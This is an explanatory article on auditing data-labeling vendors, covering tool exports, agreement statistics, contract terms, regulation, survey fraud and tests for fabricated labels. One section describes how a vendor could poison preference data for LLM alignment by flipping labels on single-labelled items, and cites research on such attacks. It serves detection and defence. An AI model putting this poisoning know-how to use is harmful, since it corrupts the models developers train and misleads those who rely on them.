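The list also shows who labelled the shared items. In a feature announcement, Labelbox says that managers can assign particular items to particular people, even in projects where several people label each item, and suggests doing so for training, audits or specialisation. A manager could also use the feature to give all the shared items to the five best annotators, which the list would reveal.

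A vendor that writes the list of double-labelled items after the answers are in can leave out the same 140 lines. The developer is better protected if it receives the list before labeling starts, or if it chooses the items itself and keeps its own copy of the list.

### What labeling tools already export

Common labeling tools export most of these records, although a vendor may object that nobody keeps such detail. For example, SageMaker Ground Truth, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores each worker's answer separately before merging the answers into one label. Each answer comes with a worker ID and the times at which the worker accepted and submitted the task, according to AWS's *Labeling job output data*. In AWS's sample record, the worker submitted the task 43 seconds after accepting it and was active for 40.5 of those seconds. If a second worker adjusts the boxes drawn on an image,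 the original boxes stay in the file beside the new ones.

For ratings of AI models' answers, AWS's *Understand the results of a human evaluation job* describes a similar record for each worker. This record also includes the name of the model that wrote each answer. AWS closed Ground Truth to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

Appen's *Guide to: Reports Page and Options Page* describes a "Full Report" with one row per answer. When the software combines answers, it leaves out those from people whose accuracy fell below the required level, but the report keeps and flags them. Other reports list disabled gold items and count each person's wrong answers that were later "forgiven". If someone got 12 of 50 gold items wrong and four of those were forgiven, the score could be 76% or 84%, and the report has the numbers needed to calculate both.

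Labelbox's export comes close to an assignment list. The *Export glossary* lists a field for the number of labels each item should have under the project's settings. This field could expose the 140 deleted answers, because it makes it easy to find items that have one label instead of two. The export can also show which of several labels was selected as the winner, and who accepted, rejected or moved the item and when. However, that history records the actions and not the answer at each step, so it shows that someone sent a label back but not what the label was before.

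The paid Enterprise edition of Label Studio keeps the fullest history, in a log that the free Community edition doesn't offer. HumanSignal's *List all annotation history items for annotation* describes entries for every submission, update, skip, acceptance, rejection and correction, with a field for the answer at each point. Entries also mark annotations that began as a copy of another annotation or as a software prediction, which a developer could use to find "second labels" that weren't independent. The log also records when someone deletes a review, and HumanSignal's *List reviews* describes a separate list that names the reviewer and can link to the corrected version.

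| Record | Ground Truth | Appen | Labelbox | Label Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's own answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who gave it | Worker ID | Worker ID | Email address | User ID |
| Time | Accepted, submitted, active seconds | Started, submitted | Seconds spent labeling, reviewing and reworking | Seconds spent labeling |
| Skipped or excluded answers | Unlabelled items stay in the file | Answers from people with low accuracy | Skipped items | Skipped answers, if selected |
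| Answer before a correction | Kept when a second job adjusts it | Kept in one of several reports | Actions only | Enterprise edition only |

None of these tools guarantees that the developer gets a complete file, because the person exporting the data chooses what to include. According to HumanSignal's *Export annotations and data from Label Studio*, the usual export in the Enterprise edition leaves out skipped answers unless someone ticks a box, and it can be limited to reviewed tasks. The Community edition includes skipped answers automatically, according to a Label Studio help page. Two honest vendors could therefore export different records of the same work.

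In Appen's newer Quality Flow system, the results for a single job contain only the latest answer to each item, and an item disappears from them once it moves to another job, such as review (Appen, *Reports in Quality Flow*). The earlier answers are in one field of a larger project report. A developer that asks for "the raw export" and receives the job results may unknowingly be looking at corrected answers. The safest course is to request a specific report by name, specify its settings, and test the request on a few dozen items before the main work begins.

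The label data usually doesn't include the version of the instructions. A dated list of changes to the instructions is enough to work it out, because the labels already have timestamps.

### The case for releasing each annotator's labels

Researchers were asking for annotators' individual answers before anyone linked them to vendor fraud. In 2021, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, argued that a single final label can erase the views of whole groups of people. They distinguished four levels of detail in published datasets:

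1. The most common is one final label per item.
2. Some datasets give the share of annotators who chose each answer.
3. Others give every annotator's answers under an anonymous code.
4. A few add information about the annotators, such as age, gender or political views.

A developer could recalculate some figures from the second level. If it knows that both annotators chose A on 400 items, both chose B on 320, and they split on 280, it can calculate percent agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, because neither depends on which annotator gave which answer. Cohen's kappa does depend on that, so in this case the developer could only narrow it to between 0.44 and 0.48. Finding one careless or dishonest person requires the codes at the third level.

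Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether final labels represent all annotators. They compared each annotator's answers with the majority's on the same items in eight yes-or-no tasks from three public datasets on hate speech, emotion and sentiment. When people judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. On sentiment, agreement was very low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. White annotators agreed with the majority slightly more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

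The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because its annotators labelled only 40 items each on average. With so few items, an annotator whose long-run kappa was 0.4 would score below 0.3 by chance about one time in five. The disgust result doesn't have this problem because the emotion annotators averaged more than 2,500 items each. In every task, annotators' own votes counted toward the majority, which inflates their agreement with it.

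The paper recommends releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and letting users decide how to combine them. It also asks dataset developers to document how they recruited and chose annotators and assigned items to them. These recommendations are meant to promote fairness, but the same records would let a developer check a vendor's agreement figure.

Some of NVIDIA's data is now public with individual answers, but preference datasets still don't reliably identify which answers came from the same person. Publication is harder to ask for than delivery, because a vendor can give a customer records under a confidentiality agreement even when it has good reason not to make them public.

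### Does this mean more surveillance of workers?

The most serious objection to delivering detailed records of what each annotator did, and when, is that keeping them is a form of workplace monitoring. noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in October 2026, and its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers through biometric identity checks before they can earn money. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole working session.

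*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints also say advertising tools from companies such as TikTok and Facebook ran while people worked, and that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

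Almost nothing on that list is needed to recalculate a quality figure. The calculation uses an answer, a code for the annotator, a time and a status, which the tool will often have already. A developer can refuse the rest. Appen's Full Report includes each person's city and IP address, and Labelbox identifies people by email address, so the vendor should remove or replace these before delivery. The replacement code should be random. If it is made by scrambling an email address with a standard formula, anyone who runs the same formula on a list of likely addresses can work out which address it came from. Label Studio has an option to remove users' details from an export, but if that leaves no identifier, nobody can tell which answers came from the same person.

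Replacing annotators' names with codes doesn't make them anonymous, because the vendor keeps the key and a developer might guess who a code belongs to if only one person on a project works in Finnish at night. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, coded records generally remain personal data for anyone who can link them back to people. The developer therefore needs to state a purpose, set a date for deleting the records and promise not to identify anyone. Workers should know that the records exist, and it would be fair to let them see their own, since an annotator dismissed for a low gold-item score may want to show that the official answer was wrong.

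Keystrokes and paste events can reveal someone who copies text from a chatbot. They help much less when the answer is one click, so a developer loses little by not collecting them for plain preference comparisons. For work that involves writing, leaving them out makes copying harder to detect, and reasonable people will weigh that trade-off differently.

### Trade secrets and cost

Vendors have commercial reasons to withhold raw records. The records show how quickly annotators work, which a customer could use to estimate the vendor's profit on each item. They also show which annotators are best, and competitors would like to hire them. They may also reveal how the vendor finds and removes cheats. Vendors have gone to court over confidential documents, as Scale AI did against Mercor.

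Random codes in place of names let the developer see that annotator 417 is excellent without learning whom to hire away. The vendor can keep its methods for detecting cheats secret and still deliver a list of the answers it removed. Working times are harder to withhold, because the developer needs them to judge whether reviews were real. One compromise is for an independent auditor to receive the full records and recalculate the figures, while the developer gets the results and a list of exclusions. This costs more, and the auditor may know less than the developer about what the labels should look like.

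A vendor that lists hidden gold items risks making them unusable in later batches. It can hand over each batch's list after that batch closes, or stop using the items once it has disclosed them.

The data itself costs almost nothing to store or send. At two kilobytes per answer, the example's 11,000 answers would take up 22 megabytes. Staff time costs more, since someone has to set up the export, replace the names and answer questions. If that took $10,000 of an analyst's time on a $500,000 contract, it would add 2% to the cost, and much less on later contracts that reuse the export. Small vendors with improvised systems would find this harder, so a developer could ask them for only the assignment list, raw labels and gold attempts, not the full review history.

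### What to put in the contract

A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, and records that nobody asked for may not exist later, as the tax agency's inspectors found when they examined USIS's work. A labeling contract could include these terms:

- The vendor delivers the raw records with every batch, in an agreed format, and payment falls due only after they arrive.
- The contract names each statistic, says which items count toward it, and specifies whether the vendor calculates it before or after review.
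- The vendor reports every exclusion, with a reason, and keeps the excluded answers.
- Nobody overwrites a raw label. A correction creates a new entry beside the old one.
- The vendor keeps the event log for a fixed period after the last delivery, perhaps two years, with personal details removed.
- The developer or its auditor may inspect the records inside the labeling tool at short notice.
- Subcontractors accept the same terms.

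The right to inspect is useful because a delivered file can be incomplete, accidentally or deliberately, and an inspector can compare it with the totals in the tool itself. Inspections work best if the developer occasionally does them on ordinary batches. An audit that happens only after a dispute begins gives the vendor warning, and USIS allegedly stopped its false reviews while auditors were on site.

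Paying a vendor for reaching a high agreement figure would give it a reason to hide disagreements, so payment should depend on delivering complete records instead.

### Do any standards or laws require raw labels?

None of the main standards and laws on data quality gives a developer a clear right to a vendor's raw labels. They require or encourage quality management, but which records the vendor must deliver depends on the contract.

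ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, first published in 2024. It covers how to measure data quality and how an organisation should manage it, including during labeling. A contract that only requires the vendor to follow ISO/IEC 5259 leaves room for dispute over which records the vendor must deliver, so the contract should also list those records.

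China regulates annotation more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires them to write clear annotation rules, train annotators, assess the quality of annotation and check a sample of it for accuracy. Companies must also explain their annotation rules to regulators on request during an inspection. The AI company is therefore responsible for checking the labels even if a vendor produced them, but the Measures don't require it to obtain each annotator's first answer. A company could meet the sampling requirement by having its own staff check some of the final labels.

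Since November 2025, the Chinese national standard GB/T 45674-2025 has set security requirements for annotating generative AI training data, covering the platform, the rules, the annotators and the checking of their work. It is a recommended standard, as "GB/T" indicates, so it does not by itself entitle a customer to anything. It also mainly covers security, not whether agreement figures are true.

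Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers training data for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers of these systems must manage how they prepare data, including annotation and labelling, and their datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The article doesn't mention agreement figures or raw labels. A general chatbot is not high-risk simply because people ranked its answers, but a developer that fine-tunes a model to screen job applicants would have to comply.

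An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The National Law Review reported the new dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Article 25 of the Act may help a developer more in negotiations. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of tools, services and components on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. These suppliers probably include labeling vendors, although the article doesn't name them. A developer could argue that it can't show its data is as free of errors as possible if it has seen only the vendor's summary. The vendor could reply that a well-checked sample of final labels is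 enough, and the text of Article 10 doesn't clearly rule that out.

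## How does a developer recalculate a report, and what can the result miss?

Suppose the vendor in the running example reports 84% agreement and also delivers its assignment list, raw labels and review history. An analyst at the developer can then redo the calculation in six steps:

1. Match the assignment list to the items the developer sent and the answers it paid for.
2. Rebuild the table of raw labels.
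3. Calculate the statistic that the contract names.
4. Work out its margin of error.
5. Break the result down by subject, pair of annotators and week.
6. Ask the vendor to explain any difference from its report.

### From records to a figure

The assignment list should have the 11,000 lines that the developer ordered, and every item number on it should be one the developer sent. The number of answers billed on the invoice should match the number delivered. If the vendor charged for 11,000 answers but delivered 10,860, it either withheld 140 answers or billed for answers that nobody gave. The analyst also checks that the two labels on each shared item come from different people, because one person's label recorded twice always counts as agreement.

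Sorting the 1,000 pairs of raw labels gives the table from earlier, with 280 disagreements, 72% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. In a real project dozens of people share the work, and "annotator 1" may be whoever comes first in the file. That order can shift kappa slightly but doesn't affect percent agreement or alpha.

The analyst can also miscalculate agreement. Labeling tools may show the two responses in random order, and a file might record "left" or "right" instead of which response won. If the tool swapped the sides for one annotator on half the items, an analyst who compared the recorded sides would get 50% agreement when the true figure was 72%. Checking a few dozen items by hand before accusing anyone would catch this.

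The analyst can get the other two figures by counting. This count uses first attempts at gold items, including those by dismissed annotators, and leaves out reviews that were too quick for anyone to have read the item.

### How precise is the result?

If the vendor used the same 1,000 items, luck plays no part in the comparison. The same labels and the same formula must give the same figure, so even a reported 73% would need explaining. The margin of error matters when the 72% stands for the other 9,000 items, or when the vendor says it measured a different sample. For percent agreement, a simple formula usually works:

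margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the agreement rate and n is the number of items. With p = 0.72 and n = 1,000, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, which gives the earlier 95% interval of 69% to 75%. Two random samples of 1,000 items from the same work would rarely differ by more than four points, so a different sample is unlikely to explain the 84%.

The formula is unreliable when agreement is near 100%. If annotators match on all 20 items in a small subject, it gives a margin of zero. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend exact intervals for estimating how many labels are wrong, and these also work for disagreements. For 20 matches out of 20, an exact interval runs from about 83% to 100%.

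Analysts can use bootstrapping to calculate an interval for kappa or alpha. In the example, the analyst draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each item's labels together, and calculates kappa for that draw. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is about 0.38 to 0.49.

How often a confidence interval contains the true value depends on the method used to calculate it. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested intervals in 81 simulated situations. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time, while the standard formula for Fleiss's kappa usually did worse. Krippendorff's earlier bootstrap for alpha doesn't keep each item's labels together, and in a simulation with 100 items, its intervals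 typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. An analyst using ready-made software should therefore check which version of the bootstrap it uses.

The interval also has to reflect how the vendor chose the shared items. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, chose whole sections for repeat labeling, so it resampled sections instead of single responses. If the vendor in the example double-labeled 20 files of 50 comparisons each, and true agreement typically varied by ten points from file to file, the interval would widen to about 67% to 77%.

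Klie and colleagues could not calculate margins of error for the agreement figures in the papers they reviewed because they didn't have the raw labels. A vendor has them and could include the margins in its report. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated tests for AI models, reports agreement on the labels from before an AI-assisted review, with intervals from 5,000 bootstrap draws. Either figure alone would have been misleading in one case, where pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average but kappa was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

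### Breaking the figure down

An average can hide one pair of annotators who seldom agree. For *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people judged whether articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, and each pair shared 40 articles:

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75.0% | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 92.5% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
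| 2 and 3 | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| All | 87.5% | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.85 |

If a vendor sent only the bottom row, its report would be accurate, but the developer wouldn't know about the first pair's low agreement. If all three pairs were equally good, there would be only a 1 or 2% chance of one agreeing this little. Even so, there is no sign in the table of a careless annotator, because annotators 1 and 2 both agreed well with annotator 3. Perhaps they happened to share the hardest articles, and reading the ten they disagreed on would probably show whether they did.

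Looking at too many groups at once produces false alarms. If the analyst splits the 1,000 comparisons by ten subjects and six weeks, each of the 60 groups has about 17 items. The margin for each group is about 21 points, and around three of the 60 will fall outside it by chance. Splitting by subject alone gives 100 items per group and a margin of about nine points. An odd result in one week's data is a reason to check the same subject or pair the following week.

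### Asking the vendor to explain

The recalculated 72% and the reported 84% are 12 points apart, and several honest mistakes could be responsible:

- The vendor excluded 140 items as unreadable and all were disagreements, which gives the 83.7% from the earlier example.
- It calculated agreement after reviewers had settled some disagreements. Settling 120 of the 280 gives exactly 84%.
- It compared each annotator with the final label instead of with the other annotator. This gives 86%, which is close but can't be the whole explanation.
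- It measured only the most recent weeks, after clearer instructions had raised agreement.
- It included training items, on which annotators nearly always match.

Missing labels can also cause differences, and these don't always favour the vendor. Software for Fleiss's kappa typically drops any item that is missing a label. Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random in three simulations with five or ten annotators. Dropping incomplete items made the average kappa about a quarter too low, while Krippendorff's alpha hardly changed.

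A good explanation reproduces the reported figure. If the vendor says it excluded 20 unreadable items, agreement could have risen to at most 720 out of 980, or 73.5%, and only if all 20 were disagreements. The developer can ask for the script and the list of items the vendor used, and run the script itself. Explanations can be false, as the one USIS gave OPM allegedly was, so it helps to ask how the vendor calculated its figure before revealing the recalculated 72%. That way, the vendor can't work backwards from the 72% to an explanation that fits.

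If the explanation holds up, the analyst can run the same script on earlier batches, which a timing mistake should also have affected. If the error appears only in weeks when true agreement was below the contract's target, the developer has good reason to doubt that it was accidental.

### When only a summary arrives

Developers who have only the report can still test a few of its figures. Suppose a vendor reports 91.4% agreement on 200 items. Like the 85.27% mentioned earlier, this figure can't come from a whole number of matches, since 182 matches give 91.0% and 183 give 91.5%.

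*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this check for averages in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The developer multiplies the reported figure by the number of items, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of items again, and checks whether the result matches the reported figure. The free software package scrutiny does this for averages and percentages.

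With 200 items, only one in five percentages with one decimal place is possible, so someone who invents a figure without considering this has a good chance of choosing an impossible one. Samples this small are common in the papers that Klie and colleagues reviewed. The test gets weaker as the sample grows, and with 1,000 items every such percentage is possible. With 200 items, the test can't check a figure rounded to a whole percentage, such as 91%, because every whole percentage is possible.

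An impossible figure shows that something is wrong, but not that anyone committed fraud. Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those had at least one figure that appeared impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and could check nine, all of which contained errors. The causes included misstated numbers of participants, missing answers, and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. They could not rule out manipulation in the articles whose authors refused or never replied.

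Sometimes the person running the test is wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on smell, in which a critic found averages that seemed impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and some of the averages turned out to be possible after all. The vendor that reported 91.4% might have a similar answer:

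- Two of the 200 items lacked a second label, and annotators matched on 181 of the other 198. That is 91.4%.
- The annotators used a six-grade scale, and the vendor gave partial credit for near-misses in steps of one fifth. A total of 182.8 points out of 200 is also 91.4%.

The developer should therefore word its question conditionally: the figure is impossible if the vendor compared exactly 200 items and counted only exact matches.

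Figures that each look plausible can still be impossible together. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) developed software that checks whether any table of whole numbers fits all the reported figures. They designed it for programs that sort items into two groups, but the same idea works for two annotators choosing between A and B. Suppose a report on 200 items gives 91.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.80, and says that annotator 1 chose A on 120 items. The 17 disagreements can divide in only 18 ways between "1 chose A, 2 chose B" and the reverse, and kappa rounds to 0.82 or 0.83 in all of them, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

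Totals are also easy to check. If a report gives agreement of 70%, 74%, 76% and 80% for four subjects with 250 items each, the overall rate has to be 75%. Overall percent agreement can't exceed the highest rate for any subject, but overall kappa can exceed the highest kappa for any subject, as in the earlier example of pooled files.

A report calculated from an invented table of counts will still pass all these tests.

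### What a correct figure can hide

Recalculation tests the vendor's arithmetic and its choice of items. It can miss falsified agreement even when the raw labels are the ones annotators submitted, because a compromised vendor may have told some of them what to submit.

Suppose someone at the vendor wants to change the labels on 20 of the 1,000 shared comparisons, all in one subject that has 40 shared items. If one annotator reverses their honest choice on those 20, the pair will match on only 28% of them, as with the saboteur described earlier. If both annotators give the answer the attacker wants, they match on all 20:

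| Who alters the 20 items | Agreement on those items | Agreement on the subject's 40 items | Agreement on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72% | 72% | 72.0% |
| One annotator | 28% | 50% | 71.1% |
| Both annotators | 100% | 86% | 72.6% |

The overall figure barely changes in either case, and both results are well within the margin of error. The breakdown by subject gives the developer a fair chance of noticing one annotator acting alone. Agreement as low as 50% on 40 items would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time in any one subject, and about 6% of the time in at least one of 25 such subjects, so a subject with agreement that low deserves a closer look.

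When both annotators cooperate, the breakdown by subject misleads the developer further. A subject with 86% agreement seems to have unusually clear instructions, so a developer looking for problems would start elsewhere. A vendor that coordinates its annotators doesn't need to falsify the agreement figure, because the altered labels raise the real one.

The annotators wouldn't have to know they were doing anything wrong. A manager could add a line to the training notes saying that the more cautious answer is always better on one subject, and honest annotators would follow it. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

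Altered labels are even easier to hide among items that only one person labelled, because these items don't enter the agreement calculation. If the vendor in the example knows which 1,000 comparisons are shared, it can reverse the labels on 200 of the other 9,000 without changing the overall agreement of 72.0% or any breakdown of it.

The labels might still reveal the reversals. Suppose the 200 reversed items all belong to a subject with 360 single-labelled and 40 shared comparisons, and honest annotators prefer the more cautious response 70% of the time. The cautious response would still win about 70% of the time on the shared items, but only about 48% of the time on the rest. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the developer would have to think of sorting the responses by caution, when it could just as easily sort them by length, politeness or the brand they recommend.

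Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, found that an annotator can steer a model just by reversing preferences, and that earlier attacks reversed more labels than necessary. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also considers reversed labels a practical threat, but cites an analysis suggesting that an attacker who adds new comparisons instead may need many of them.

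A developer worried about a particular subject can read the altered and unaltered labels on that subject, but on open-ended questions it may be hard to tell a planted preference from an ordinary one. The difference is much clearer if the developer compares the labels with the choices of people outside the vendor who haven't seen the vendor's training notes.

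## Can a vendor fabricate the raw data as well?

Recalculating a quality figure relies on each raw label being the judgment of the listed annotator. A vendor could invent the labels, or have a few people submit them under many annotator codes, and then produce an assignment list, timestamps and gold-item attempts to match. The recalculated agreement would equal the reported agreement because both would come from the same false data. No public case involves a labeling vendor, but two companies that sold survey responses did something similar for about ten years, even to clients with safeguards against it.

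### The Op4G and Slice survey fraud

Op4G ("Opinions for Good") was a market research firm in New Hampshire. It paid a panel of people a small amount for each survey they took and sold the answers to clients. Slice MR, based in Illinois, worked the same way. Most of the public detail comes from the *Plea Agreement* (2025) that Ryan Stoudt signed in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire. Stoudt sold surveys for Op4G and later became Slice's chief revenue officer. He agreed that the government had the evidence to prove the facts in the agreement.

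Around 2014, three Op4G executives decided to raise revenue by fabricating responses, which they called "trade". They and others recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary respondents. The conspirators paid the ants for each survey and gave each an ID number to track their progress. Some ants lived in the United States and others in countries such as Serbia, India and Brazil. Shared spreadsheets had a tab for each ant, with separate links so that one person could take the same survey many times. The conspirators sometimes mixed false responses with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

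Clients who had safeguards looked at individual responses, much as a developer with raw labels would. The conspirators coached the ants past each check, according to the plea agreement and to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire:

| What clients did | How the conspirators got around it | Closest check on labels |
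|---|---|---|
| Threw out surveys completed too quickly | Told ants how long to stay on a survey | Time spent on each comparison |
| Threw out repeated surveys from one internet address | Encouraged ants to hide their addresses with a VPN | One person for each annotator code |
| Asked screening questions to find the right kind of person | Told ants what to answer | Proof of an annotator's qualifications |

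An email that Stoudt sent in March 2020 shows how this worked. The survey was for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular class of drug, and the target was 10,000 completed surveys, starting with a trial run of 50. Stoudt had tested the survey and told the team that it took two to three minutes. He also told them twice that it had no open-ended questions, so nobody would have to write out an answer.

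Around 2018, some of the conspirators began moving the operation from Op4G to Slice. Investigators recovered emails, data and invoices indicating that fabricated responses helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over the last six years. Between 2014 and early 2025, the companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that included such responses. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google, a children's hospital and several universities.

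Prosecutors charged eight people, and at least four have pleaded guilty. Stoudt accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, the charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the court scheduled the first three sentencings for May and June 2026. In August, Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* reported guilty pleas but no sentences.

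The case concerns surveys, where a company sells access to particular people. Psoriasis patients on one class of drug are hard to find, and it was cheaper to pay someone else to click through the questions. A labeling vendor has the same temptation if a developer orders 500 comparisons by cardiologists. It has much less if the developer orders ordinary comparisons, because a person who reads the items properly costs little more than one who pretends to.

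The fraud also shows why event logs can mislead. Every ant opened the survey, spent time on it and submitted answers, so a log of those actions would have been accurate. A labeling vendor could likewise have one person label each shared item twice, under two codes. In the small experiment described earlier, people matched their own answers only 68% of the time after three days, so the resulting agreement figure could look like that of two ordinary annotators.

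### What invented labels tend to get wrong

A vendor that doesn't want to pay annotators can generate the labels with a program or a spreadsheet. It then has to imitate many people at once, and several kinds of mistake in doing this are common enough to test for.

The developer can first check whether the disagreements are concentrated on the hard items. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 shared comparisons are easy and 600 are hard, with agreement of 90% and 60%, as in the earlier example. Honest annotators would disagree on 40 easy items and 240 hard ones. A forger who invents one set of answers and changes a random 28% of them for the second annotator would also get 280 disagreements, but about 112 of them would fall on easy items. The developer's staff can sort the items into easy and hard without seeing the labels, then compare the disagreement rates. Even if they sort only 70% of items correctly,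 honest annotators would disagree on about 22% of the "easy" group and 33% of the "hard" one, while the forged rate would be about 28% in both.

A developer that pays for five labels per item doesn't need to judge difficulty. With the same mix of easy and hard items, honest annotators would split three to two on about 25% of items. If the forger spread the disagreement evenly, the share would be about 20%, and with 1,000 items that gap is too large to be luck. The forger can get around this by asking a chatbot how close each comparison is and putting the disagreements on the closest ones. Liao and colleagues found that this kind of prediction worked fairly well.

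People who fill in thousands of rows by hand get tired and start copying blocks. A developer can search for **repeated sequences** by listing all 11,000 answers in the order of submission and looking for long stretches that occur twice. If A and B are about equally common, dozens of 20-answer stretches will recur by chance, but the odds of any 40-answer stretch recurring are less than one in 10,000. The search should skip stretches with only one answer, because an annotator who clicked A many times in a row would also produce a repeat. A forger can avoid long repeats by using a random number generator.

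**Working hours** can be checked with arithmetic. If a comparison takes four minutes, 11,000 answers take about 733 hours. Five annotators could do that over six weeks at roughly 24 hours a week each, but not over a weekend, because each would need to work 147 hours in 48. Overlapping sessions and annotators who never pause are also suspicious, though an honest person may leave two items open or share an account with a colleague. A forger who anticipates these checks can add more annotators and spread out their sessions.

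Written reasons used to be harder to invent in bulk. A developer can search for identical or nearly identical comments, ignoring stock remarks such as "both are correct but A is shorter", which honest annotators often write. Copied comments about specific details are much stronger evidence of fabrication. But a chatbot can now write 11,000 different reasons that mention the right details. The developer's staff can read a sample and check that each reason fits the choice beside it. This exposes a vendor that generated the comments and choices separately, but not one that had the chatbot produce both together.

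The invented annotators may also be **too alike**. Suppose 20 people contributed 100 labels each to the shared items. Chance alone would typically move each person's agreement rate by about 4.5 percentage points, so honest rates should range from the low 60s to about 80%, or wider because some people are more careful than others. Twenty honest rates would almost never all fall between 71% and 73%. The same test works for how often each person chooses A, or how long they take. A forger can pass it by giving each invented annotator a level of skill and a few habits, which takes a competent programmer an afternoon.

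Each of these answers is easy by itself, but fixing one fault can create another. Copying a real annotator's labels preserves realistic habits and hours, but two annotators who match on every item look suspicious. Changing 28% of the copied labels at random brings agreement down to 72%, but spreads the disagreements evenly over easy and hard items. Using a chatbot to choose where the annotators disagree fixes that, but may leave the chatbot's own tendencies in the labels, which Zhang and colleagues' method for detecting shared AI use might pick up. A forger who knows all the tests can run them before delivery and keep adjusting the data until it passes.

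Real people posing as someone else don't need to fake human pauses, habits or typing. NORC's *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* describes human fraud as still the main kind in online surveys, and treats a fraud rate of roughly 40% as a sign that detection works poorly. NORC, a research organisation, is arguing for recruiting respondents from verified addresses, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

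### How much do individual records help?

The best numbers come from medicine. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reported on 526 trials that researchers submitted to a medical journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor there, looked for false data in all of them. For 153 trials he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and for the other 373 only the paper and other published material:

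| | Trials with patient records | Trials without them |
|---|---|---|
| Carlisle found false data | 67 of 153 (44%) | 6 of 373 (2%) |
| False data bad enough to ruin the trial ("zombie") | 40 of 153 (26%) | 3 of 373 (1%) |

Many of the methods were simple. Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that copied blocks stood out, plotted columns in the order supplied, counted how often each final digit appeared and recalculated the published statistics. Summary figures rarely revealed false data, but in one paper all 32 reported rates were based on even numbers of patients, which would happen about once in four billion times if the counts were independent. Carlisle also tested, from the summary figures alone, whether the patient groups differed more at the start than random assignment would explain. At the threshold another leading journal had used, 61 of the 73 trials with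 false data passed this test.

The gap between 44% and 2% overstates how much the records helped Carlisle find false data. Until March 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when something already looked wrong, so the trials with records were more likely to contain false data in the first place. It then began asking for them routinely from seven countries that submitted many papers. Carlisle still found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets that arrived after the change, or 43%, so suspicion about particular papers can't explain most of the gap. The choice of countries might explain some of it.

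Carlisle also uses "false" broadly, to cover impossible values and wrong calculations as well as invented data, whether or not the authors knew. He writes that the paper's main weakness is that it records his opinion, and that he trusted authors less if they had submitted a bad trial before. The journal published two of the trials after helping the authors correct what it took to be minor, unintentional errors. As with the GRIM test, an impossible value doesn't show what caused it. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a paper on spine surgery trials, argues that only an investigation can determine the cause.

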